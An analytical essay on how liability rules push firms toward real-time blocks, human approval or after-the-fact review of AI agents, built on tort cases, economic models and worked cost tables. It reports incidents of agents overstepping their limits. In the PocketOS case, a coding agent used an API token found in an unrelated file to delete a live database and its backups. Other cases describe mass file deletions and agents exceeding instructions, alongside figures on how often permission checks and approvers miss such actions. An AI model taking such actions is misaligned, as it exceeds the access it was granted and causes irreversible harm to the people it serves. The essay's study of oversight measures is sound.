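# Whether Liability Rules Push Firms Toward Real-Time Control or After-the-Fact Review of AI Agents

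## The two kinds of safeguard and what each is worth

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making a payment, changing code or sending a message, rather than only producing text for a person to use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system whose tools let it run code, call outside services or message other agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, also requires some degree of independent planning over several steps. Under either definition, the difference from a chatbot that matters for liability is that an agent's mistake, such as a wrong payment, can do damage without a person first believing it or acting on it.

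Firms that run agents guard against such mistakes in two ways. Real-time control is any safeguard that can stop or hold an action before it takes effect, such as an automatic block, a spending limit, a human approval or a shutdown switch. After-the-fact review means examining logs and outcomes once actions have taken effect, to reverse, report, learn from or document them. Both cost money, and a firm with a fixed safety budget has to split it between them.

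Liability law can affect how firms split their spending between control and review, because a firm that harms other people may have to pay them, and whether it pays can depend on the safeguards it had in place. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, sets out the usual economic assumption that a company may forgo a further precaution if the claims it expects would cost less than the precaution, though Herbosch grants that ethics and reputation also matter. By the same reasoning, if a dollar of review lowers a firm's expected payments more than a dollar of control, firms will tend to buy review, whether or not it prevents more harm.

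### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026, it was using a coding agent, Cursor, for a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the software that is supposed to be separate from customers' live data. Cursor was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In liability terms, Cursor's maker and Anthropic were developers, the firms that build an agent or its model, and PocketOS was the deployer, the firm that uses the agent.

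The agent ran into a credential mismatch. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it then found an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, which deleted the storage volume holding the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see. This took nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

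Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so slow detection was not the problem. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. By Saturday morning, renters were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails to supplement a three-month-old backup. That account predates the recovery. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

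*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, explains why both the loss and the recovery were possible. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface for software, were immediate and permanent. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups that customers did not see, and it restored the data from its side. Within days, the company extended the 48-hour window to the API, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) records.

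Crane says that every Railway token effectively gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, Railway already had a safeguard that would have held the command, but it did not cover the route the agent took. PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. Such rules may reduce errors, but they are not real-time control because they cannot stop a command once the agent issues it.

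### Delayed execution, sampled approval and rollback

Several safeguards fall between blocking an action outright and reviewing the logs later. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person may approve every action, approve only significant steps while staying able to interrupt, approve only critical steps such as deleting a database, or only observe, with an audit afterward. IMDA also acknowledges in its framework that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, which is why the intermediate safeguards get so much attention.

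Delayed execution lets the agent finish its part but holds back the effect. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, a post that predates the PocketOS case, describes the mechanism. The system schedules the volume for deletion in 48 hours, emails the administrators, and destroys the data only if no cancellation signal arrives. The same code deleted volumes immediately when a request lacked the delay setting. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) applies the idea to whole tasks. Its system makes an agent's reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds outward-facing actions in an outbox to be checked. *Cordon* reports a modest increase in approvals and delay.

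Delayed execution counts as real-time control because the action has not yet taken effect. But the person who cancels it works much as a reviewer does, reading an alert about something the agent has apparently finished. The drawback is the delay. Waiting two days hardly matters for a deletion but may be intolerable for a payment to a supplier who will not ship until paid.

Sampled approval requires a person to approve some of an agent's actions and lets the rest through. Reviewing a random one in ten can stop at most a tenth of the errors, so random sampling is mainly useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong. Choosing actions by risk stops harm more effectively. Of about a million agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' traffic, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a firm whose agents took a million actions a year would need 8,000 approvals, or about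 22 a day, to cover all the actions that appeared irreversible.

Approvers are also more likely to refuse dangerous commands when the queue is short. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through permission prompts, one of which the research vendor had replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

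Rollback returns a system to the state it was in before the action. It counts as review because the action has already taken effect, but someone has to prepare for it beforehand. *POLAR* (2026) describes two research systems that do this. SagaLLM writes a compensating step for each action when it builds the workflow and runs those steps in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each bounded batch of actions and keeps a running list that an undo program can work through backward. Without such preparation, a firm can learn from its log exactly what it lost but has no means of recovering it.

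### When review can do the work of control

Review can stand in for control when the harm is reversible, grows slowly and comes to light early.

Reversibility requires more than recovering lost data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party on whose authority the agent acts must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. PocketOS recovered its data but met only the first condition. Railway's backups supplied the record, but PocketOS could not restore from them itself, and renters had already been to the counter by the time Railway did. A refund might compensate those renters, but it would not restore the earlier state.

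Disclosure cannot be reversed, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. *Parallax* (2026) makes a practical distinction between actions inside and outside the firm's own systems. A saved copy can make almost any change inside them reversible, but the firm may be unable to undo emails or calls to other companies' services. For those, it has to rely more on checks before the action.

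The available figures are consistent with agents seldom taking irreversible actions but often having the means to. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115, or 57%, in their most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. Anthropic's 0.8% is far lower, but it counts uses rather than tools, and agents spend most of their time on things like file edits. Neither figure is firm. A reviewer who mostly approved AI-suggested ratings matched only 75 of 148 draft labels in the catalogue and, where they differed, usually rated the tool as harder to undo. Anthropic's figure comes from its own model's classification of single actions, seen out of context.

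The longer an error goes unreviewed, the more harm it can do and the harder it is to roll back. When Waghmare and Sufi tested file recovery, restoring a saved snapshot erased legitimate edits that someone else had made after the agent's. A merging procedure kept those later edits when they were in a separate paragraph but left overlapping ones unresolved. An error that might take one command to undo within the hour may take a whole project to undo after a month of other people's work.

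A little arithmetic ties these conditions together. Let *a* be the share of the eventual harm that has already happened when the firm has noticed the error and is in a position to act. Let *b* be the share of that past harm that the firm can undo. If the firm can also prevent all the harm still to come, review saves a fraction

1 − *a*(1 − *b*)

of the total. Suppose an agent sets a subscription price too high and the firm would otherwise overcharge its customers for a year. A monthly reconciliation catches the mistake when *a* is one twelfth, so review saves at least 92% of the harm even before any refunds.

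Agents' worst errors, by contrast, tend to happen fast. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Knight Capital's faulty trading software ran for 45 minutes in 2012, which is far longer. At such speeds *a* is practically 1 before anyone looks, so the value of review depends only on *b*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television. If no copy survived, *b* was zero and review could have saved nothing.

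PocketOS falls somewhere in between. The data loss was complete in nine seconds, but nearly all of it was reversible. The disruption to rental businesses grew by the hour, and the ten-minute warning did little to limit it because nobody could act on the warning for days. A firm that pays for faster alerts but not for a tested way to restore its systems may benefit very little.

### Negligence, strict liability, care and activity level

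Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution a court requires. If a deployer's agent destroys a client's records, the deployer owes nothing under this rule as long as its safeguards met the standard, however large the loss. The victim usually has to prove that the firm took too little care, and Herbosch expects that to be hard when the system is complex and the firm holds the evidence. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls negligence the dominant form of accident liability.

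Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A court must decide whether the firm caused the harm and how large the harm was, but not whether the firm's safeguards were good enough. Shavell notes that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

Care means the precautions a firm takes each time it carries out an activity. For a firm that uses agents, an automatic block on large payments and a weekly audit of the logs both count as care. Activity level means how much of the activity the firm carries out, which here is the number of tasks it gives to agents. A firm can reduce harm by giving agents fewer tasks, but a negligence rule gives it little reason to do so.

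Economists judge both rules by total cost, which is what the firm spends on care plus the harm that still occurs. In Shavell's notation, *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm if one happens. The best level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so another dollar of care is worthwhile only if it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar.

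In the simplest version of the model, both rules lead firms to this level. Under strict liability, the firm bears the whole sum and so minimizes it. Under negligence, if the court has set the standard at the right level, meeting it costs the firm less than falling short and paying for the harm. An agent's deployer must also divide the spending *x* between control and review.

### A running example

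In this invented example, a firm's agent takes 1,000,000 actions a year. Fifty of them go wrong, and each error costs people outside the firm $40,000, so expected harm is $2,000,000 a year. Real-time control costs $600,000 and stops 80% of the errors, leaving ten. Review costs $150,000 and cuts the harm of each remaining error by 40%, to $24,000. The formula above gives this 40% if four fifths of the harm happens before the firm can act and the firm can undo a quarter of that portion: 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4.

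| Safeguards | Safeguard cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Review alone | $150,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Control alone | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both | $750,000 | $240,000 | $990,000 |

Buying both is cheapest for society, but only by $10,000. The margin is small because control and review are partial substitutes, so each prevents less harm when the other is in place. Review prevents $800,000 of harm on its own. When it is added to control, only ten errors remain for it to address, and it prevents $160,000, barely more than its cost. Control prevents $1,600,000 of harm on its own and $960,000 when added to review. A firm that valued each safeguard separately and added the results would overstate their combined value by $640,000.

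The margin is so small that modest changes in the assumptions alter the ranking of the options. The next table shows the totals in dollars with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Neither | Review alone | Control alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000,000 | 1,350,000 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| Review saves nothing, because harm is immediate and irreversible | 2,000,000 | 2,150,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,150,000 |
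| Review saves 70% of the harm | 2,000,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | 870,000 |
| Control stops 89% of errors | 2,000,000 | 1,350,000 | 820,000 | 882,000 |
| Control stops 13.6% of errors | 2,000,000 | 1,350,000 | 2,328,000 | 1,786,800 |
| False stops cost $400,000 a year | 2,000,000 | 1,350,000 | 1,400,000 | 1,390,000 |

Control alone is cheapest if review saves less than 37.5% of the harm of an error, and review alone is cheapest if it saves more than 62.5%. Using both makes sense only between those thresholds. Few firms will have errors that all fall in the same range, so a firm whose agents both edit internal files and email customers does better to calculate this separately for each kind of action. IMDA's advice to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps is a rough version of that calculation.

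The two rows that vary the strength of control use rates that Anthropic measured in an experiment, where an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and human testers caught 13.6%. If the control worked as well as the automatic check, too little harm would remain for review to be worth its $150,000 cost. A control that caught only as much as the testers did, but still cost $600,000, would be worse than having no safeguards. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic sells the product that contains the check. But Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in ordinary use, which is consistent with the testers' low catch rate. These figures are a reason not to assume that a human approval step stops most errors just because a person could stop them.

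False stops, in which a control holds up a harmless action, are the other cost that is easy to overlook, and the $600,000 does not include them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. At the 0.4% rate, the firm in the example would have about 4,000 false stops a year.

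Whether false stops matter depends on how much each one costs. A coding agent usually just retries once, since it finds another way to proceed, but a false stop for an agent that pays invoices or confirms orders might mean a late fee or a lost sale. Once the average cost passes $90, review alone becomes the cheapest option. A stricter filter lowers that threshold sharply. The first stage of Anthropic's check, on its own, missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. That would mean 85,000 false stops a year in the example and, with the other figures unchanged, review alone would become cheapest at an average cost of a little over $4 per false stop.

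Firms also learn from review, which the example leaves out. Railway extended its 48-hour window to the API because it had worked out how the PocketOS deletion happened. If review led the firm in the example to a fix that prevented one of the ten errors that get past control, the firm would save another $24,000 a year, and the margin in favor of buying both would more than triple.

These totals include all harm to other people, but a firm choosing safeguards counts only the harm it expects to pay for. If it expected to pay for none, it would compare only the safeguard costs of $0, $150,000, $600,000 and $750,000, and buy nothing.

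## Under negligence, find out which safeguards a court will count

Under negligence, how much a firm expects to pay depends on what a court would say it should have done. Predicting the firm's spending therefore requires working out which safeguards a judge or jury would expect it to have and which they would never examine.

### Naming a precaution and weighing its cost

A negligence case usually depends on an untaken precaution, the specific safeguard that the plaintiff says the firm should have used. If an agent deleted a client's records, the plaintiff has to point to a missing safeguard, such as a digital key that could not delete them, and not only to the deletion. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) lists failure to identify such a precaution among the grounds on which American judges rule for the defendant as a matter of law.

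Courts make an exception for kinds of accident that usually result from negligence. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, the jury may infer negligence from the accident itself. *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (Grady, 1994) notes that courts apply the doctrine to crashes of commercial airliners, even one that disappeared without a trace, but less readily to crashes of small planes. The doctrine would help a victim who cannot see the firm's logs, but it is hard to predict whether a court would treat an agent's error more like an airliner crash or a small-plane crash.

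Once the plaintiff has named a precaution, the court has to decide whether it was worth taking. The best-known test comes from a shipping case. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, dealt with a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

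*B* < *P* × *L*.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so *P* has to mean the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves, as Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. In the running example, each action has a 50-in-a-million chance of causing $40,000 of harm. Control lowers that chance to 10 in a million, which prevents $1.60 of expected harm per action at a cost of $0.60, so a firm with no safeguards is negligent. The comparison is much closer for a firm that has control but lacks review. Review would cost $150,000 a year and prevent $160,000 of harm, so on these figures due care requires both.

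The burden can include more than the price of the safeguard. Hand evidently counted inconvenience, since he remarked that the barge must not become its attendant's prison. A firm could similarly argue that a court should count the harmless actions a control would hold up. If these false stops cost $400,000 a year, the burden of control rises to $1,000,000. A firm with no safeguards would still be negligent, because control would prevent $1,600,000 of harm. But a firm that already had review would not be, because adding control would prevent only another $960,000. To argue this convincingly, the firm would need to have measured its false stops before the accident.

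### Paying only for the harm the precaution would have avoided

For a firm choosing between control and review, the way Hand divided the damages in *Carroll Towing* matters as much as his famous formula. An attendant on board could not have kept the barge from breaking loose, because the men handling the lines would have ignored any protest. But he would have noticed the leak, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. So Hand let the barge's owner, which was suing for its own loss, recover in full for the collision but made it bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

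The missing attendant was, in effect, a reviewer. So a court can treat review as part of due care, but a firm that omits it should be liable only for the harm that review would have avoided. The next table applies that limit to the running example, with yearly figures.

| The firm has | It lacks | Cost of the missing safeguard | Harm the safeguard would have prevented | All harm that occurs without it |
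|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Review | $150,000 | $160,000 | $400,000 |
| Review | Control | $600,000 | $960,000 | $1,200,000 |

If courts apply the limit, a firm that skips review saves $150,000 and expects to pay $160,000, so its incentive to review is weak. If one victim in ten failed to sue, the expected payment would fall to $144,000 and the firm would do better without review. The incentive to use control is much stronger, since a firm that skips it saves $600,000 and expects to pay $960,000.

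Applying the limit to agents means asking what a missing safeguard would have done. An expert may be able to test an automatic block by running the logged command through it, but the parties have to argue about what a human approver would have noticed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a firm with no approval step could argue that an approver would probably have let the command through.

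### Industry custom and cheap automatic blocks

A firm may also defend itself by showing that its competitors take no more care than it does, which helps but does not settle the case. *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932) concerned two tugs that each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs' masters owned the radio receivers on board, which were not working. With working sets, they would have heard a forecast of stronger winds. Four other tows had already taken shelter because of a milder forecast and other signs.

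Only one towing line regularly supplied receivers, so the tugs' owner had not departed from any general custom. Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." A suitable receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained.

A firm that follows industry custom may still lose a negligence case, but doing less than is customary gives the plaintiff an additional argument. Weil notes that courts may treat a departure from customary practice as evidence of negligence.

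By analogy with the radios, automatic blocks should become part of due care as they get cheaper and more reliable, even before most firms adopt them. A plaintiff could point to firms that already use them, such as Railway, whose delay on dashboard deletions would be useful evidence that the device existed and that customers could tolerate it. The analogy is limited because a block sometimes stops an agent from doing legitimate work, which a radio receiver does not do to a tug.

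Better automatic blocks can also lead a court that follows the Hand formula to require more automation and less human attention. Suppose the firm in the example installs an automatic check that stops 89% of errors. For a firm that previously had only review, the check would prevent $1,068,000 of harm, so a court should expect the firm to install it if the total burden is below that amount. Only 5.5 errors a year would then get through, and reviewing them would prevent only $88,000 of harm, too little for review to pass the Hand test. A human approver who caught 13.6% of the remaining errors would prevent about $30,000 of harm, less than one person's salary.

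Courts make a similar comparison in some design-defect tests for products, but a negligence case is about what the firm did.

### Why a careful firm gives its agents too many tasks

Even if the firm buys every safeguard that a court would require, it still causes $240,000 of harm a year and pays for none of it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that this leads firms to do more of the activity than is best for society.

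Let *z* be the number of tasks the firm gives to agents and *b*(*z*) the benefit it gets from them. Each task requires *x* of care and causes expected harm of *p*(*x*)*h*. Society does best when the firm maximizes

*b*(*z*) − *z*[*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*].

The firm should therefore add tasks until the benefit of one more falls to *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a firm that meets the standard of care owes no damages, so it maximizes *b*(*z*) − *zx* and keeps adding tasks until the benefit of one more falls to *x*. The extra tasks, each with a benefit between *x* and *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, do more harm than good.

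If each action in the example is a separate task, due care costs $0.75 per task and the remaining harm is $0.24. The firm will give agents any task worth more than $0.75, although the social cost of a task is $0.99. A task worth $0.80 earns the firm $0.05 and leaves society $0.19 worse off.

This calculation assumes that each additional task requires $0.75 of safeguards. But an automatic block may cost the same no matter how many tasks pass through it. If all the safeguards were like that, an additional task would add nothing to the firm's safeguard costs, and the firm would delegate tasks worth only a few cents. The gap between the firm's cost and society's would still be $0.24 per task.

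Shavell's result also depends on the victims being strangers to the firm. If they are the firm's own customers and know how much harm to expect, they treat that harm as part of the price and buy less. Customers who underestimate the risk buy too much. A business that uses a supplier's agents probably has only a rough idea of how often they go wrong, so its purchases may respond only weakly to the risk.

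Courts could in principle ask whether the firm should have used agents for a task at all. Shavell thinks they avoid such questions because they would have to decide how far a person ought to drive, or how much a factory ought to produce. Weil adds that courts avoid judging the choice between safer and more dangerous ways of doing the same thing, such as driving a compact car or an SUV. For the same reason, they might not examine a firm's decision to use a general-purpose agent where a simple script would do. A court that cannot regulate the number of tasks can demand extra care instead. In Shavell's model, the best standard of care under negligence is usually higher than it would be if courts could control activity directly, partly because the extra cost discourages activity that is barely worthwhile.

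Negligence can also produce too little activity. Weil describes an example by David Gilo and a coauthor in which a factory can avoid building a taller smokestack by staying small. At low output it earns $1,000 and causes $110 of harm, so a court would not require the smokestack, which costs $120. At high output it would earn $1,100 and cause $130 of harm, so a court would require the smokestack and the factory would keep only $980. The factory therefore stays small, although society would be better off with high output and the smokestack.

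The same thing could happen to a firm with agents. Suppose the firm already has review and control would cost a flat $600,000. Control prevents $0.96 of harm per action, so it passes the Hand test only above 625,000 actions a year. A firm considering 700,000 actions would need to earn more than $8 on each of the last 75,000 to cover the cost of control. Otherwise it would keep its volume just below 625,000 and rely on review.

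### Precautions that no court examines

In Shavell's model, firms engage in too much activity only because courts leave activity out of the standard of care. Shavell concluded more generally that firms will often choose badly on anything else courts leave out, such as research into safer technology.

Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, goes further and argues that care and activity level differ only in whether courts consider the precaution when deciding negligence. Suppose a man can cycle home along a dangerous highway or take a longer, safer path. Taking the path less often could be a lack of care or a higher level of a risky activity. Dari Mattiacci proposes calling a precaution "care" if courts consider it and "activity level" if they do not. An injurer who can avoid liability by taking due care will take only the precautions that courts consider.

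In his model, each additional precaution that courts examine improves people's incentives but also raises the cost of gathering evidence, the likelihood of mistakes and the amount of litigation. Under the best rule, courts stop when examining the next precaution would cost more than it is worth. Even sensible courts will therefore ignore some useful safeguards, mainly ones that are hard to verify or have little effect.

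In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) gives reasons a court might ignore a precaution. The court may be unable to observe the precaution, such as how often a driver checks the mirrors. It may not know that the precaution exists. Or it may know so little about the precaution's costs and benefits that any standard would be guesswork. For example, a construction firm might keep an old crane because it expects a plaintiff would struggle to prove a clear need for a new one.

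Courts may have the same trouble with agents. They can easily establish whether a firm held monthly reviews and someone signed the reports. They will find it harder to judge whether a filter had sensible thresholds or whether its designers should have foreseen a particular sequence of commands.

Suppose a court can check only whether the firm documented its reviews. The firm then spends $150,000 on review and nothing on control, because control would cost another $600,000 without reducing its liability. The total cost to society is $1,350,000, compared with $990,000 if the firm used both safeguards. If the court cannot tell a real review from a signed form, the firm may sign the form and skip the review. Society then bears the full $2,000,000 of harm plus the cost of the paperwork.

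A court that could instead check only for control would do little damage in this example. The firm would spend $600,000 and society would bear $1,000,000, which is $10,000 more than in the best result. The loss is small because the example assumes that control stops most errors. Such a court would do more damage when errors are slow and reversible, because review then provides most of the benefit.

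Firms will rarely know for certain which safeguards a court will examine. Shavell notes that even a chance of examination gives a firm some incentive to adopt a safeguard, though perhaps too little. If the firm in the example already has review, it will buy control only if it thinks a court is at least 62.5% likely to hold it liable for omitting control, since $600,000 is 62.5% of $960,000. If it already has control, it will buy review only if the corresponding chance is at least about 94%. A lawyer's advice that the firm would probably be held liable would therefore be enough to justify adding control but not review.

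### Uncertain standards and hindsight

Courts may also misjudge the cost or effectiveness of the precautions they do examine, and so set the standard too low or too high. Shavell adds that mistakes in measuring how careful someone was can lead people to take excessive care. This is because, in the usual model, a small shortfall makes a firm liable for the whole harm, so a little extra care is a cheap way to avoid a large bill. Weil likewise argues that even small errors that are equally likely to go either way substantially distort how much care people take.

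Grady thinks economists have exaggerated this problem because their models leave out causation. In those models, someone who drives too fast past a school is liable even for hitting a child who darted out so close that driving at a reasonable speed would not have prevented the accident. If courts hold people liable only for the harm that the missing precaution would have prevented, falling slightly short of the required care no longer leads to a large liability.

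For the firm with the 89% automatic check, review would cost $150,000 and prevent only $88,000 of harm, so the firm ought to go without it. Without review, $220,000 of harm still occurs each year. If a court that found the firm negligent for skipping review would charge it for all of that harm, the firm would buy review whenever it thought such a finding more than about 68% likely. If the court would charge it only for the $88,000 that review would have prevented, the firm would never buy review. Wasteful review is therefore most likely where courts have trouble working out how much harm review would have prevented.

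Excessive caution can also reinforce itself. If many firms add an unnecessary review to be safe, that review becomes the industry's custom. A firm that leaves it out then has to explain why it does less than its competitors.

Hindsight also pushes standards up. The Hand formula depends on how likely the accident looked beforehand, but courts apply it afterward, when people tend to overestimate how predictable the accident was. In the 89% case, a court that overestimated the error rate by a factor of 1.7 would conclude that the firm should have had review.

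Hindsight probably favors control more than review. The plaintiff chooses the untaken precaution after learning what went wrong, so it can be very narrow, such as a confirmation step for a single deletion command, which seems to impose almost no burden. But the firm did not know in advance which command would cause trouble. To be sure of stopping this one, it might have needed confirmation steps for hundreds of others, and those would have caused false stops. The firm can explain this to a jury, but the plaintiff's argument is simpler.

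Firms have some protection from negligence claims when they could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. Grady recounts the 1856 English case *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks*, in which a new system of fire hydrants failed in exceptional cold and flooded a house. The company had seen ice on the plugs but had no experience of what the ice would do, and the court held that the company had not been negligent. This defense weakens as more incidents are published. After PocketOS, a firm would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to find a stray access key and use it to delete a database.

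### Lapses of attention

Many safeguards work only if a person remembers to use them. In 1988 the legal scholar Mark Grady distinguished durable precautions, which someone puts in place once, from nondurable ones, which someone has to repeat every time. An automatic block is durable, while reading each command before approving it is nondurable.

*Technology & Torts* (De Mot and Depoorter, 2010) describes his theory that new technology often gives people control over risks that used to be left to nature. A dialysis machine saves patients who would once have died of kidney failure, but someone has to connect it correctly and keep checking it. Nobody does such things perfectly, and courts do not accept the difficulty of remembering as an excuse. A person can therefore take every sensible step to avoid lapses and still be liable for the few that occur, which creates pockets of strict liability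 within negligence law.

The Hand formula helps to explain why. Once an approver is sitting at the screen, reading one more command takes a few seconds. That burden is tiny compared with the harm a bad command could do, so missing almost any bad command looks negligent when a court considers it alone. The comparison leaves out the effort of staying alert through thousands of harmless commands.

De Mot and Depoorter put that cost into a model. A person faces *N* moments at which harm *H* could occur. Spending *c* on training or reminders gives a probability *R*(*c*) of remembering the precaution. If the person forgets, harm follows with probability *p*. Taking a nondurable precaution costs *x* each time, so the total expected cost is

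*c* + *R*(*c*)*Nx* + [1 − *R*(*c*)]*NpH*.

A durable precaution costs *y* once and covers all *N* moments:

*c* + *R*(*c*)*y* + [1 − *R*(*c*)]*NpH*.

The last term in each formula is liability for lapses. The model assumes that people remember a single task more easily than a repeated one, and that spending on remembering is more effective for a single task. If the repeated precaution also costs at least as much in total (*Nx* ≥ *y*), people forget it more often and face higher expected costs than with the durable one. They therefore have a reason to prefer the durable precaution or, if none exists, to do less of the activity.

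The draft illustrates lapses with a nurse who must use a machine properly 500 times a year, at a cost of $100 each time. Each failure carries a 2% chance of harm. The draft's text puts the harm at $10,000, but its calculation uses $100,000, the figure used here. Four hours of training cost $5,000 and give the nurse a 99% chance of remembering each time. Twenty hours cost $25,000 and raise that chance to 100%.

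| | 4 hours of training | 20 hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Taking the precaution | $49,500 | $50,000 |
| Expected liability for lapses | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total | $64,500 | $75,000 |

The nurse chooses the shorter course and expects about five lapses a year. The table includes all the expected harm, so this course is also cheaper for society and the nurse's decision is reasonable. Each lapse is still negligent under the Hand test, because it saves $100 and creates $2,000 of expected harm.

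Suppose that control in the running example consists of human approval. Ten errors a year get through and, with review in place, cause $240,000 of harm. If courts treat each error as a lapse, the firm pays for all of that harm, and its total cost rises from $750,000 to $990,000, the same as under strict liability. An automatic block with the same price and catch rate would leave the firm's cost at $750,000, because a firm isn't negligent just for using a reasonable block that missed something. The firm would therefore pay up to $240,000 a year extra for an automatic block that was no safer than its approvers.

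One useful effect of liability for lapses is that a firm that pays for every error its approvers miss bears $0.99 per task, so it stops delegating tasks worth between $0.75 and $0.99. But Cooter and Porat argue in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* that even a reasonable person lapses from time to time, and that liability for such lapses distorts both the care people take and the activities they choose. The firm's willingness to overpay for automation is one such distortion.

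The comparison with strict liability overstates what the firm would pay in some cases. An approver who reads a command carefully and is still deceived by it has not committed a lapse. Grady's later work finds that American juries often forgive lapses, such as failing to check a blind spot while driving or leaving a sponge in a surgical patient, and that trial courts have become less likely to order a new trial when juries do so. If juries forgave half the lapses in the example, the firm would pay $120,000 instead of $240,000. They may be less forgiving toward a company that gave one employee a thousand commands a day to approve, because the company chose that workload.

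Liability can also make lapses more common. De Mot and Depoorter point out that repeated tasks interfere with one another, so a doctor who checks one machine more often for fear of a lawsuit may forget to check another. A firm that responded to liability by sending more commands for approval might also see more lapses. De Mot and Depoorter allow that repetition sometimes makes a task easier to remember, which could reverse their result. But approving commands does not seem to be such a task, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse as a session went on.

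Better rollback may have a similar side effect, because a firm that becomes good at reversing its agents' errors may let its approvers become careless. In the model, people may invest less in remembering a precaution when a lapse does less harm. If a new treatment reduced the harm in the nurse example from $100,000 to below $5,000, a $100 check would prevent less than $100 of expected harm and would no longer be worth making. Less care makes sense for errors the firm can reverse, but the same approvers may also be responsible for payments and messages that it can't.

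### Automatic blocks, human approval and periodic review

Negligence pushes firms most strongly toward automatic blocks. A block that stops fast or irreversible harm prevents a lot of harm for its cost. A plaintiff can usually show whether the firm had one and may be able to show what it would have done. A firm isn't liable for the errors that get past a reasonable block, as long as it keeps the block in working order. The tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* had radios on board, but the radios were broken, and a filter that nobody has updated since the agent acquired new tools may help the defense no more than those radios did. Maintenance is also a repeated task that someone can forget, but it comes up far less often than approving commands.

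The push toward human approval is weaker, and negligence sometimes discourages it. A firm with no approver can argue that approval would have cost too much or that an approver would probably have missed the error. Once the firm has an approver, the plaintiff can instead argue that the approver should have read that one command, which would have taken almost no effort and might well have prevented the harm. A firm may therefore face more liability with inattentive approvers than with none. Firms would probably keep human approval for the few actions where a court would clearly demand it, such as large irreversible payments, and replace it with blocks elsewhere. A short approval queue also makes lapses less likely, so for those few actions the firm's interest and the public's largely coincide.

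Negligence gives firms more reason to hold periodic reviews when harm grows slowly. A monthly review would not have prevented a deletion like the one at PocketOS, so a plaintiff gains little by proving that the firm never held one. It would have prevented most of the harm from a year of overcharging, so a firm that never held one faces a serious risk of liability. Reviews, like approvals, must be repeated, but twelve reviews a year give a firm far fewer chances to lapse than thousands of approvals, and someone who forgets on Monday can usually catch up on Tuesday. Each review also produces a dated report to show the court, though the firm's logs may be used as evidence against it. Where courts can verify that a review took place but not whether it was any good, negligence gives firms a reason to hold reviews but little reason to make sure they find problems.

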